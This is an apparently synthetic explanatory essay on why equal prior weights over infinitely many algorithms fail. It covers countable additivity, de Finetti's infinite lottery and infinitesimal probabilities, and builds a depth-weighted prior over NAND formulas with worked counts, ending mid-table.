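# Priors over infinitely many algorithms: why equal weights fail and how depth-weighted circuit priors work

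## Algorithms, circuits and priors

In Bayesian statistics, a prior probability distribution, or prior, assigns each competing hypothesis a probability before any data come in. These probabilities, or weights, are non-negative and add up to one. Data then change the weights, and the new weights form the posterior. In many problems there is enough data that the choice of prior matters little, but it matters a great deal when the hypotheses are algorithms. Infinitely many algorithms fit any finite record of inputs and outputs, and some of them give different outputs for any input the record leaves out. Because these algorithms all fit the data equally well, their relative weights in the posterior depend only on the prior.

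The algorithms here are Boolean circuits, fixed networks of logic gates that turn a few input bits into one output bit. There are infinitely many circuits, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one, so a prior over all of them must favour some. It can, for example, favour circuits in which the signal passes through few gates in a row.

### Updating when a hypothesis either fits or fails

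Write h for a hypothesis and S for the data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

P(h | S) = P(S | h) × P(h) / P(S)

where P(h) is the prior weight of h, P(S | h) is the likelihood (the probability of the data if h is true), and P(S) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses.

The algorithms considered here always return the same output for the same input. If the record contains no errors, the likelihood is therefore 1 if an algorithm reproduces every output in the record and 0 otherwise. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), a paper on how neural networks learn, uses this 0-1 likelihood and writes P(S) for the total prior weight of all algorithms that fit the record. An algorithm h that fits has posterior P(h)/P(S), where P(h) is its prior weight, and any other algorithm has posterior zero. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives the same formula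 for algorithms that fit.

The update sets the probability of every algorithm that contradicts the data to zero and multiplies the rest by the same factor. Suppose algorithms A, B and C have prior weights 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, and the data contradict A. The weights of B and C add up to P(S) = 1/2, and dividing by this raises B to 3/4 and C to 1/4. B remains three times as probable as C. Among algorithms that fit the data, every difference in posterior probability comes from the prior. An algorithm with a prior weight of zero stays at zero, however well it fits.

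### Circuits, formulas and programs

*Defining computation* (2019), a computer science textbook chapter, informally defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for computing an output from an input by a sequence of elementary steps. A program is an algorithm written in a fixed language. *Complexity Theory* (Arora and Barak, 2007) describes a Boolean circuit as a diagram that shows how to derive an output from an input by combining basic operations such as AND, OR and NOT.

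The NAND gate alone can replace AND, OR and NOT gates. It takes two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and otherwise returns 1. NAND(a, a) gives NOT a, negating NAND(a, b) gives a AND b, and NAND(NOT a, NOT b) gives a OR b. *Defining computation* proves that these substitutions turn any circuit of s AND, OR and NOT gates into a NAND circuit of at most 3s gates. From here on, a circuit means a fixed wiring of NAND gates with k input bits and one output bit.

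The exclusive-or function XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ, has a NAND circuit of four gates. As a program it reads:

```
u = NAND(x, y)
v = NAND(x, u)
w = NAND(y, u)
output = NAND(v, w)
```

Each line corresponds to one gate, and any circuit can be translated into this kind of program and back. These programs have no loops and take a fixed number of input bits. More general programs can loop, and their length can only be defined using a universal machine (a machine that can run any program), which raises separate problems.

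A circuit's size is its number of gates, which is four for the XOR circuit. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which is three here, for instance through u, v and the output gate. Depth measures how long the computation takes when gates can work in parallel, as the University of Washington lecture notes *Turing machines and Boolean circuits* explain. The University of Waterloo's *Boolean Circuits & Formulas* also counts the inputs as gates, while Wyeth and Sturtivant's *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) excludes them because they appear in every circuit. The count here excludes them too.

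A formula is a circuit whose wiring forms a tree, so no gate's output goes to two places. The XOR circuit is not a formula, because both v and w use u. Building u twice makes it a formula with five gates and the same depth of three. Any circuit can be turned into a formula this way without changing its depth, but the size can grow enormously. Ten NOT operations in a row take ten gates as a circuit but 1,023 as a formula, because each NAND(a, a) needs two copies of the gates that compute a. Beame and Biswal (2008), in *Formula Size, Circuit Depth, and Parallel Complexity Classes*, measure a formula by its leaves, the places where an input enters the tree. A formula with two-input gates has one more leaf than it has gates, so their measure and the gate count order formulas identically.

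All algorithms of the same depth form a level. One can also define levels by size or program length. Wyeth and Sturtivant use a construction close to the depth-based one, but sort circuits into levels by number of gates.

### One function, infinitely many circuits

A function specifies the output for each input, and a circuit is one way of computing that output. *Defining computation* describes confusing the two as a common mistake. The mistake is serious for priors because there are finitely many functions but infinitely many circuits.

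With k input bits there are 2^k possible inputs, and a function may assign 0 or 1 to each independently, so there are 2^(2^k) Boolean functions: 16 for two input bits, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. Each function has at least one circuit. The University of Waterloo notes prove this by building a circuit from the function's truth table. For every row with output 1, the circuit has AND gates that detect exactly that input, and OR gates join the detectors.

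A function that has one circuit has infinitely many. Adding two NOT gates in a row to a circuit's output leaves the output unchanged, so the new circuit computes the same function with two more gates and two more units of depth. This step can be repeated without limit.

Since there are finitely many functions, a prior can give each of them the same weight. With two input variables, each would get 1/16. But nobody could learn anything about unseen inputs from data with such a prior. Suppose the data show that x=1, y=1 gives 0 and that x=0, y=1 gives 1. Four of the sixteen functions fit, one for each way of filling in the two missing rows. On the unseen input x=1, y=0, two of the four return 1 and two return 0, so the probability of a 1 is still 1/2, as it was before any data. With more input variables, the same happens on every unseen input. For data to affect predictions on unseen inputs,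 the prior has to give functions unequal weights, and one way to do that is to weight the circuits that compute them.

The weights on circuits pass to functions by addition. The induced prior of a function f is

P(f) = the sum of P(c) over all circuits c that compute f.

Wyeth and Sturtivant define their circuit prior by this step, which mathematicians call a pushforward. They interpret the induced prior as a belief that an output pattern is more likely if many relatively likely circuits compute it. Other models induce priors in the same way. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) takes neural networks with random parameters, each of which computes one of the 2^(2^n) functions of n input bits, and uses how often each function appears as a prior on functions.

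### Counting formulas by depth

To spread a weight over a level, one has to know how many algorithms the level contains. For formulas the count is short. Take two inputs, x and y, and let T(n) be the number of NAND formulas of depth at most n. At depth 0 there are only the bare inputs, so T(0) = 2. A formula of depth at most n is either a bare input or a NAND gate with two formulas beneath it, each of depth at most n−1. There are T(n−1) choices for the left one and T(n−1) for the right one, so

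T(n) = 2 + T(n−1)².

The order of a gate's inputs matters, so NAND(x, y) and NAND(y, x) are counted as different formulas. The number of formulas of depth exactly n is T(n) − T(n−1).

| Depth n | Formulas of depth at most n | Formulas of depth exactly n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 38 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,446 | 1,408 |
| 4 | 2,090,918 | 2,089,472 |

At depth 5 the total passes four trillion. Each extra level of depth roughly squares the count, whereas ordinary exponential growth multiplies it by a fixed factor at each step. This faster growth is called doubly exponential. It occurs because a full tree of depth n has 2^n leaves, and each leaf can be x or y, so the full trees alone give 2^(2^n) formulas. At depth 4 they account for 65,536 of the two million formulas.

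Aho and Sloane (1973), in *Some Doubly Exponential Sequences*, studied recurrences that square the last term and add something small. One of their examples counts bare binary trees by height, using the argument above that removing the root leaves two shorter trees. They proved that such sequences follow k^(2^n) for some constant k, up to rounding. For NAND formulas on two inputs, k is about 2.483. This value comes from Kristof (2002), in *A072191*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The entry gives the constant as 1.5758, which must be squared here because the entry lists the same numbers shifted by one place.

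The 38 formulas of depth at most 2 are few enough to sort by hand according to the function each one computes. Giving each formula a weight of 1/38 induces the following prior.

| Function | Formulas | Induced prior of each |
|---|---|---|
| x; y; "if x then y"; "if y then x" | 6 each | 6/38 |
| AND; constant 1 | 4 each | 4/38 |
| NAND; OR | 2 each | 2/38 |
| NOT x; NOT y | 1 each | 1/38 |
| The other six, including XOR | 0 | 0 |

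Equal weights on formulas produce very unequal weights on functions here, and a function with a shorter formula doesn't always get more weight. NOT x needs only one gate and gets 1/38, while "if x then y" has no formula of depth less than 2 but gets six times as much because more formulas compute it.

In the earlier record, x=1, y=1 gives 0 and x=0, y=1 gives 1. Only NOT x and NAND fit this record. NOT x has one formula and NAND has two, so P(S) is 3/38 and the posteriors are 1/3 for NOT x and 2/3 for NAND. On the unseen input x=1, y=0, NOT x returns 0 and NAND returns 1, so the predicted probability of a 1 is now 2/3. The prediction favours 1 only because of a counting convention, which treats NAND(x, y) and NAND(y, x) as separate formulas. If order did not matter, the odds would be even again.

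For larger random formulas, the link between a function's probability and its simplicity is firmer, though it depends on how the formulas are drawn. Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues (2014), in *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions*, took random trees of AND and OR gates, let the tree size go to infinity, and derived a relation between the probability of a function and the size of its smallest tree. *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas* reports similar results by Lefmann and Savický for other models. It also reports a contrary result by Savický that, under broad conditions, formulas grown level by level compute all functions with equal probability in the limit of great depth. Those models therefore induce a flat prior over functions in that limit, and a learner with a flat prior learns nothing about unseen inputs.

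XOR also fits the record, but it has no formula of depth less than 3. The cut-off at depth 2 therefore gave it a weight of zero, which no data can raise. Raising the cut-off to 3 includes all sixteen functions of two inputs. With more inputs the necessary depth rises, and any cut-off still excludes infinitely many formulas. A prior that excludes none has to spread its weight over an infinite list, and then it matters whether the weights have a finite sum.

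Mathematicians call weights with a finite sum integrable, a term from calculus. On a list of separate items, with each item counted once, the integral is just the sum. Dividing integrable weights by their sum makes them add up to one, which is why statisticians also call such a prior normalisable, or proper. For example, the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have the sum 2, so halving each of them gives a proper prior. A prior whose weights have an infinite sum is improper. Weights can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do.

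## Why equal weights on infinitely many algorithms cannot sum to one

All NAND formulas can be put in a single list, starting with the two of depth 0, then the four of depth 1, then the 32 of depth 2, and so on. Each depth has finitely many formulas, so the list reaches every formula after finitely many steps. Circuits and programs can be listed too, because each has a finite description. Mathematicians call an infinite set that can be listed this way countably infinite.

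Suppose every algorithm on the list has the same weight w.

- If w is positive, the first N algorithms together weigh N × w, which exceeds 1 once N is greater than 1/w.
- If w is zero, the weights add up to 0 + 0 + 0 + ... = 0.

If infinitely many formulas all get the same weight, their sum is zero when that weight is zero and infinite when it is positive, so it is never one. Choosing a very small positive weight only means that it takes more formulas for the total to exceed one. At one trillionth per formula, the formulas of depth at most 5 already have a total weight of more than four.

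The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this proof for a lottery with infinitely many tickets. Its two cases need different assumptions. The case of positive w requires only that weights are ordinary real numbers and that they obey finite additivity, the rule that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Nobody in the debate rejects this rule. The case of w = 0 needs countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite lists of hypotheses. Without countable additivity, one can consistently hold that each algorithm has probability zero and that one of them produced the data with probability one.

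### Reasons for countable additivity

Andrey Kolmogorov included an equivalent of countable additivity in his 1933 axioms for probability, but he didn't claim that the meaning of probability required it. *On rereading Savage* (2021) reports that he found it "almost impossible to elucidate its empirical meaning". *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) notes that he recommended the axiom only as expedient. Many central theorems depend on it, including the strong law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent trials settles at its expected value with probability one.

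Priors over algorithms also depend on countable additivity. The induced prior of a function adds up the weights of the infinitely many circuits that compute it, and without countable additivity this sum need not equal the function's probability. One could then know the weight of every circuit and still not know the probability of any function.

These are reasons of convenience. Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* gives two arguments that are not, and one of them, taken from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is about bets. Suppose a woman gives every algorithm probability zero of having produced the data. She should then be happy to sell, for 1/3 of a dollar, a promise to pay one dollar if algorithm 1 produced it, since she sees the sale as pure profit. For the same reason, she should sell the same promise about algorithm 2 for 1/9 of a dollar, about algorithm 3 for 1/27, and so on. She collects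 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ... = 1/2 dollar in total, but some algorithm did produce the data, so she pays out a dollar and is certain to lose 50 cents.

Easwaran shows that this argument does not apply to uncountable sets, such as the points on a line. To lose money there, the seller would have to collect a positive payment on each of uncountably many bets, and those payments would add up to infinity. This answers critics who had complained that any argument of this kind would also rule out a uniform draw from an uncountable set, which most of probability theory allows.

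The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, the best-known opponent of countable additivity, rejected betting arguments of this kind because they need infinitely many bets. As Howson explains, de Finetti pointed out that people dislike risk, so a collection of bets can be unacceptable even if each bet is fair. He thought it harmless to assume that fair bets are acceptable together when there are only two or three small ones, which is all that finite additivity needs, but he saw no reason to assume it for infinitely many. He therefore called a set of probabilities coherent if no finite set of bets guarantees a loss.

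Easwaran's other argument doesn't involve bets, so de Finetti's complaint about infinitely many bets doesn't apply, which makes it the more persuasive of the two. It compares two lotteries with the same tickets and exactly one winner each, and assumes that neither lottery can give every ticket a better chance than the other does. Suppose one lottery draws an algorithm with equal weights of zero, and the other draws algorithm n with probability 1/2^n. Every algorithm is more likely to be drawn in the second lottery, which violates the assumption. It is hard to deny that the second lottery is possible, since we can run it by tossing a coin until it lands heads and counting the tosses, so we should give up the equal weights.

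### Keeping an infinite sum and comparing ratios

One way around the proof is to use an improper prior that gives every algorithm weight 1, so the weights sum to infinity. Only the ratios between weights matter, and before any data they are all 1.

Statisticians do use improper priors. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) traces many of them to the search for a prior that favours no value over another. Improper priors often work, and the blog post *Improper Priors* (2016) gives a simple example. The data come from a bell curve centred on zero with unknown standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the data spread. Every positive σ gets the same weight, so the total is infinite. The first observation is 6. After multiplying by the likelihood, the weights fall off like 1/σ for large σ, so the total is still infinite. After a second observation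 of 42, they fall off like 1/σ², and the total is about 0.0047. Dividing the weights by this total gives a posterior that sums to one.

This works because a curve with a huge spread gives any particular observation a low probability, so each observation shrinks the weights on such curves. According to *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010), it works in general only if the prior times the likelihood has a finite total, and some improper priors never meet that condition, however many observations come in.

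This happens with equal weights on deterministic algorithms. Infinitely many of them fit the record, each with likelihood 1, so the total weight stays infinite after every update. Allowing for errors in the record doesn't help, because the infinitely many formulas for the same function then have the same positive likelihood, and these likelihoods still sum to infinity.

The ratios remain defined, but they only show which algorithms the data have ruled out. The ratio is 1 between any two algorithms that fit, and 0 between one that the data contradict and one that fits. The probability that an unseen input gives 1 is the total weight of the fitting algorithms that return 1 on it, divided by the total weight of all fitting algorithms. Both totals are infinite, so their quotient is undefined. Giving equal weights to functions instead makes the totals finite, but every unseen output is then equally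 likely to be 0 or 1, as with the sixteen functions of two inputs.

Some statisticians defend posteriors with an infinite total. According to *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017), such a posterior can express ignorance that remains after seeing the data, and may mean that more data are needed. In the example with σ, one more observation was enough. For circuits, only a record of all 2^k possible inputs would settle the predictions, which would leave nothing to predict.

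*Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) has a more practical proposal, based on work by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Although the whole set has infinite weight, probabilities make sense relative to any part of it with finite weight, such as the formulas of depth at most 2, with their equal weights of 1/38. But the probabilities depend on the maximum depth chosen, and equal weights don't determine which cut-off to use. In the earlier record, x=1, y=1 gives 0 and x=0, y=1 gives 1. Given that record, the probability that x=1, y=0 gives 1 is 67% among formulas of depth at most 2, 58% with a maximum depth of 4, 71% with 5, and about 42% with 8.

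### Taking the limit of equal weights

If no single cut-off is right, one could give equal weights to ever larger finite sets of algorithms and take the limit of the probabilities. Number theorists do this with whole numbers. The share of even numbers among the numbers from 1 to n approaches 1/2 as n grows, so they say the even numbers have asymptotic density 1/2. This agrees with the common intuition that a random number is even half the time.

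The usual defence of improper priors also relies on limits. *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009) says that the most convincing justifications show that the posterior from an improper prior is a suitable limit of posteriors from proper priors, such as priors on the sets {1, ..., i} for growing i. The same paper warns that convergence in the sense it uses is not always good enough. Here the limit isn't a proper posterior at all, because the posterior probability of every formula tends to zero as the maximum depth grows. For example, NAND(x, x) shares the posterior equally with the other formulas that fit the two-row record, so its probability is 1/3 at maximum depth 2, 1/832 at depth 3 and 1/54,516 at depth 4.

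The prior weight of each formula also tends to zero. Many sets of formulas don't get sensible probabilities either, although the even numbers do. The set of formulas whose depth is even is an especially bad example.

| Maximum depth | Weight of each formula | Share of formulas with even depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 33% |
| 2 | 1/38 | 89% |
| 3 | 1/1,446 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 1/2,090,918 | 99.9% |

Each new level contains so many more algorithms than all earlier levels combined that it almost completely determines the share with even depth. At depth 5 that share drops below a ten-thousandth of one percent, and it keeps swinging forever as depth increases. The statement "the algorithm has even depth" therefore has no limiting probability, even though its meaning is clear.

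Whole numbers have this problem too, in a milder form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* mentions the numbers with an odd number of digits, whose share keeps swinging between about 10% and 90% as the range grows. It also notes that the odd numbers have density 1/2, as do the numbers n for which n plus its number of digits is even, but the overlap of these two sets has no density. This matters for learning from data because an update keeps only the algorithms that fit every row of the record, which are the overlap of the sets that fit each row.

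The limits that do exist depend on the order of the list. If two odd numbers follow each even one, the share of even numbers approaches 1/3 instead of 1/2. Whole numbers have a customary order, but algorithms can be ordered by depth, size or program length. A list that alternates between formulas of even and odd depth would bring the troublesome share of even-depth formulas to exactly 1/2. Equal weights were supposed to avoid favoring some algorithms over others, but the result depends on how someone chooses to order the list.

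Mathematicians have tried to define "uniform" for an infinite list. *On the probability that two random integers are coprime* (2018) compares three definitions. The strictest requires a set's probability to equal its limiting share whenever that share exists. Another requires a set's probability to stay the same when every number in it shifts by one. The loosest requires only that, for each m, the remainders after division by m be equally likely. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) points out that even the strictest definition doesn't fix a unique probability for sets without a limiting share, and proposes a stronger one that determines the probability of more sets.

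We can also extend the idea of a limit so that every bounded sequence has one, which gives every set a probability. *Fair Infinite Lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten, 2010) discusses one such extension, the Hahn-Banach limit, which agrees with the ordinary limit wherever that exists. But there are many such extensions, and depending on which one we choose, the set of formulas of even depth can have any probability from 0 to 1. They also all assign zero to each single ticket and one to the whole set, so they violate countable additivity.

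### De Finetti's infinite lottery

De Finetti saw nothing wrong with this. He imagined a lottery with one ticket for each whole number, in which every ticket has probability zero and yet some ticket is certain to win. He argued that if we accept a uniform draw from ten tickets and from the points of a line segment, we have no good reason to forbid one from a countably infinite list.

The best argument against countable additivity is that it forces every prior to put at least 99% of the probability on some finite set of algorithms. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven algorithms are enough. De Finetti thought it strange that a purely formal axiom should force anyone to hold such a lopsided opinion. *On rereading Savage* reports that the American statistician Leonard Savage also knew of no argument that established countable additivity, and preferred not to make it a postulate.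 *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012) recounts that de Finetti told the mathematician Maurice Fréchet that giving up the axiom also removes the need to restrict which events have a probability.

The drawback is that conglomerability fails. A probability is conglomerable over a set of possible observations if, whenever your probability for a claim would lie in a certain range after each possible observation, it already lies in that range now. For example, if you know you will be at least 90% sure of rain whatever the forecast is, you should be at least 90% sure already.

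The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example, which Howson describes and which carries over to algorithms. A fair coin decides how someone picks an algorithm. On heads, all algorithms have the same probability, zero. On tails, algorithm n has probability 1/2^n. You then learn which algorithm came up, say number 5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is now

P(heads | 5) = (1/2 × 0) / (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/32) = 0.

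The same happens with number 6 or number 6 million. You know before looking that you will become certain of tails whatever number you see, yet your probability for tails is only 1/2. Howson cites a proof by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that, under fairly general conditions, this mismatch arises for some countable set of possible observations whenever a probability takes infinitely many values and is finitely but not countably additive.

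De Finetti replied that such results are "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Howson thinks this dismisses a near-contradiction, but he doesn't rest his case on conglomerability, because countably additive probabilities can also fail it when there are uncountably many possible observations. He proposes a weaker rule than countable additivity: if each claim on an infinite list has probability one, then so does the claim that all of them are true. In de Finetti's lottery, each ticket has probability one of losing, so Howson's rule would give probability one to all tickets losing, which is impossible. So someone who finds countable additivity too strong can still have a reason to reject the lottery. But the rule assumes that certainty carries over from infinitely many premises to their joint conclusion, and a defender of the lottery can reject that assumption.

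Even if one accepts the lottery, giving every algorithm equal weight does not determine the probability of any function. *Prime-Residue-Class of Uniform Charges on the Integers* (2018) explains that zero weights fix the probability of a finite set at zero, and of a set that leaves out only finitely many items at one, but leave the probability of every other set open. The set of formulas for a given function is always one of these other sets, since infinitely many formulas compute the function and infinitely many do not. Equal zero weights are therefore compatible with a probability of 99% for NAND, or of 1%, or with any other way of dividing the total among the sixteen functions of two inputs. One would have to choose those probabilities separately, and they alone would determine what anyone learns from data.

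De Finetti's lottery treats single algorithms equally, but it also causes trouble with finite sets of them. For any depth, even a billion, it assigns probability one to the algorithm being deeper.

### Infinitesimal weights

One can also allow the weights to be infinitesimal. An infinitesimal is a positive number so small that no finite number of copies adds up to 1. The proof relied on N × w exceeding 1 once N is greater than 1/w. If w is infinitesimal, 1/w is larger than every ordinary whole number, so no N is large enough. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed that such numbers are consistent and follow the usual rules of arithmetic. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) argues that a fair lottery on the whole numbers needs them if the tickets' probabilities are to add up to one in some generalised sense.

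Wenmackers and Horsten ask for four things from such a lottery:

- every ticket has the same chance;
- every set of tickets has a probability;
- that probability is a sum over the tickets in the set;
- it makes no difference which number is on which ticket.

Finite lotteries have all four properties, but an infinite lottery can't have the last one, that relabelling makes no difference. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. If relabelling made no difference, the even numbers, the odd numbers and all numbers together would have the same probability, which would violate even finite additivity.

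Wenmackers and Horsten start with the shares that asymptotic density uses. For the even numbers, these are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, as the lottery grows by one ticket at a time. They treat the whole sequence as a single number instead of taking its limit. To compare such numbers, they need a rule for ignoring some positions, which a free ultrafilter provides. It specifies which sets of positions count as "almost all". A set that misses only finitely many positions always counts, and exactly one of any set and its complement counts. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at almost all positions.

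The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... then becomes an infinite number, called α, and each ticket has probability 1/α. These weights add up to one, but in a sum with α terms, which extends beyond the ordinary infinite list. The ordinary infinite sum of these infinitesimals has no defined value, so the usual countable additivity still fails.

Infinitesimal weights are attractive as priors because no algorithm starts at zero, so data can raise the probability of any of them. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, consider it an advantage that one can condition on events of infinitesimal probability.

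The weak point is the choice of ultrafilter. Wenmackers and Horsten acknowledge that there are many and that they see no reason to prefer one. In their example, the probability of the even numbers is either exactly 1/2 or smaller by an infinitesimal, depending on the choice. *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries* (Kremer, 2014) showed that the probabilities of some sets are far less determinate. For the NAND formulas, if one applies the construction to the sequence of shares in the table above (33%, 89%, 2.4%, 99.9% and so on), the probability that an algorithm has even depth is infinitesimally close to 1 if the even maximum depths count as almost all, and infinitesimally close to 0 if the odd ones do. Exactly one of these must hold, but equal weights do not determine which.

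No one can write the ultrafilter down, either. Lauwers (2017) proved in *Infinite Lotteries, large and small sets* that, even under very weak conditions, showing that such lotteries exist requires something like the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that asserts that certain objects exist without constructing them. Wenmackers and Horsten had already replied to this kind of objection by pointing out that the finitely additive alternative needs a free ultrafilter too. That is a fair defence against de Finetti, but it is little help to someone who wants to calculate a posterior.

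Pruss (2014), in *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries*, argues that infinitesimal weights are too small. An infinitesimal is smaller than 1/2^n for every n, so the draw that gives algorithm n probability 1/2^n still makes every algorithm more likely than the equal draw does. Easwaran took his comparison of lotteries from Pruss, who had first used it against infinitesimals. Dubins's example also applies almost unchanged. Whichever algorithm is drawn, the probability that the coin landed heads falls from 1/2 to an infinitesimal.

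Bottazzi and Katz defend infinitesimals against several critics, including Pruss and the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Williamson considers a coin tossed infinitely often. "All tosses land heads" and "all tosses after the first land heads" look alike, since each is an infinite run of heads, but infinitesimal probabilities have to make the first less likely. Bottazzi and Katz reply that an endless sequence numbered 1, 2, 3, ... is already a mathematical model of a very long run of tosses, and that in a different model, removing a toss makes the run shorter, so the two events no longer look alike. They also show that common assumptions about an idealised fair spinner fit more than one model, with or without infinitesimals, and they see no harm in having several.

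The reply is reasonable for coins and spinners, where the mathematics stands in for a physical process. It is weaker for algorithms, because the formulas themselves form an endless list, and choosing another model of that list would mean changing the hypotheses. Pairing each formula with its own double negation matches all the formulas one to one with those that end in a double negation. Of the 2,090,918 formulas of depth at most 4, only 38 end that way, and the share shrinks towards zero as the maximum depth rises. With infinitesimal weights taken along these depths, the complete list has probability one, but the formulas that end in a double negation, which are a relabelled copy of that list, have an infinitesimal probability.

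Wenmackers (2023) suggests that several theories of probability can coexist, each with its own strengths and range of use, and that a fair infinite lottery may make sense in some of them. That may well be right for the lottery, but learning from data requires a prior that gives definite predictions, and ordinary unequal weights can supply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest case, which assigns 1/2 to the first ticket, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. Every ticket has a positive chance and the sum is one, but to weight algorithms this way, someone has to decide which ones come early on the list.

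## The depth-weighted circuit prior, built and tested on an example

One way to order algorithms is by circuit depth. The depth-weighted prior assigns a total probability of 1/2 to the circuits of depth 0, 1/4 to those of depth 1, 1/8 to those of depth 2, and so on. The prior divides each depth's total, called the level mass, equally among the circuits at that depth.

One can draw a circuit from this prior in two steps.

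1. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and let n be the number of tails before that. Depth n comes up with probability 1/2^(n+1).
2. Pick one of the circuits of depth n, each with the same chance.

Wyeth and Sturtivant had the same two steps in mind for their prior, with the number of gates in place of the depth. If N(n) is the number of circuits of depth n, a circuit c of that depth has weight

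P(c) = 1 / (2^(n+1) × N(n)).

These weights add up to one. The N(n) circuits of depth n together weigh 1/2^(n+1), because N(n) cancels. Adding the levels from 0 to n gives 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/2^(n+1) = 1 − 1/2^(n+1), which approaches 1 as n grows. The weights are all positive, so they have the same sum in any order, whereas the shares that came from equal weights changed with the order of the list.

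If the bare inputs are left out, depth starts at 1 and depth n should get mass 1/2^n, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If depth started at 0, the masses 1/2^n would add up to 2 rather than 1.

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* mentions equal weights as an option for a finite list of hypotheses. The depth-weighted prior uses equal weights only within a level, where the list is finite.

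For NAND formulas on two inputs, the counts found earlier give the following weights. The last column shows minus the base-2 logarithm of each weight, in bits, so a weight of 1/8 corresponds to 3 bits.

| Depth | Level mass | Formulas | Weight of each | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 32 | 1/256 | 8 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1,408 | 1/22,528 | 14.5 |
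| 4 | 1/32 | 2,089,472 | 1/66,863,104 | 26.0 |

The total mass of a level halves at each step, but the weight of a single formula falls much faster because the mass is divided among many more formulas.

A sampler can draw evenly from the formulas of depth exactly n without listing them all. It first draws evenly from the T(n) formulas of depth at most n. To do this, it picks a bare input with probability 2/T(n), and otherwise places a NAND gate and draws the two formulas beneath it, independently and evenly, from those of depth at most n−1. If the result is shallower than n, the sampler discards it and tries again. It keeps 97% of attempts at depth 3 and nearly all of them at greater depths.

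Most formulas drawn from the prior are small, but a few are very large. Formulas of depth 10 have about 820 gates on average, and each additional level of depth roughly doubles that average while halving the chance of drawing a formula that deep. The expected number of gates is therefore infinite, even though every formula drawn is finite and the weights add up to one.

### Every level must be finite and non-empty

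The proof divides each level mass by the number of circuits in the level, so that number must be finite and greater than zero.

NAND formulas meet this condition. The earlier recurrence gives a finite count at every depth, even with k bare inputs instead of two. Every depth has at least one formula, because NAND(a, a) is always one deeper than a.

Circuits that reuse a gate's output also meet the condition, provided every gate feeds the output, directly or through other gates. If we count back from the output, the first step has one gate, the second has at most two, the third has at most four, and so on. A circuit of depth n therefore has at most 2^n − 1 gates, and there are only finitely many ways to wire them up.

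Without that proviso, the construction fails even at depth 1. Take the single gate NAND(x, y) as the output, and add a second, idle gate whose output goes nowhere. The longest path from an input to the output still passes through one gate, so the depth is still 1. Adding more idle gates gives infinitely many circuits of depth 1, which would have to share the mass of 1/4 equally. The proof that ruled out equal weights on all algorithms rules this out too. Wyeth and Sturtivant's circuits may contain idle gates, but each level still contains finitely many circuits because every idle gate counts towards the size.

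Gates with unlimited numbers of inputs can cause the same failure. If a NAND gate may take any number of inputs, including repeats, then NAND(x), NAND(x, x), NAND(x, x, x) and so on are different circuits of depth 1 that all compute NOT x. Forbidding repeats makes the number of formulas at each depth finite again, though it grows even faster than before. With two inputs there are 5 formulas of depth at most 1, 33 of depth at most 2 and 8,589,934,593 of depth at most 3. Forbidding repeats isn't enough if a circuit may contain duplicate gates, because one can connect any number of copies of NAND(x, y) to the same gate. The number of input bits also has to be fixed, because with an endless supply of variables there are already infinitely many circuits of depth 0.

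A proper prior is still possible in all of these cases. For example, we could multiply the weight of a circuit with m idle gates by 1/2^(m+1). But the prior would then penalise idle gates as well as depth, and we would have to choose that penalty.

An empty level does less harm. Suppose we sort the sixteen functions of two inputs by the depth of their shallowest formula. There are 2 functions at depth 0, 3 at depth 1, 5 at depth 2, 6 at depth 3, and none deeper. The four occupied levels would get a total weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16, and the remaining 1/16 would go to empty levels. Dividing every function's weight by 15/16 makes the weights sum to 1.

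### The weights of the sixteen functions

The bare input x is a formula of depth 0 with weight 1/4, or 64/256. Five formulas of depth 2 also compute x, each with weight 1/256. One is NAND(NOT x, NOT x), and the other four take the NAND of NOT x with either NAND(x, y) or NAND(y, x), in either order. These four work because NAND(x, y) and NAND(y, x) are both 1 wherever NOT x is 1. The induced prior of x is therefore 69/256.

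The table gives these sums for all sixteen functions, in 256ths. The last column includes the formulas of depth 3, rounded to one decimal.

| Function | Formulas at depths 0, 1, 2 | Weight to depth 2 | Weight to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x; y | 1, 0, 5 each | 69 each | 69.5 each |
| NAND | 0, 2, 0 | 32 | 37.3 |
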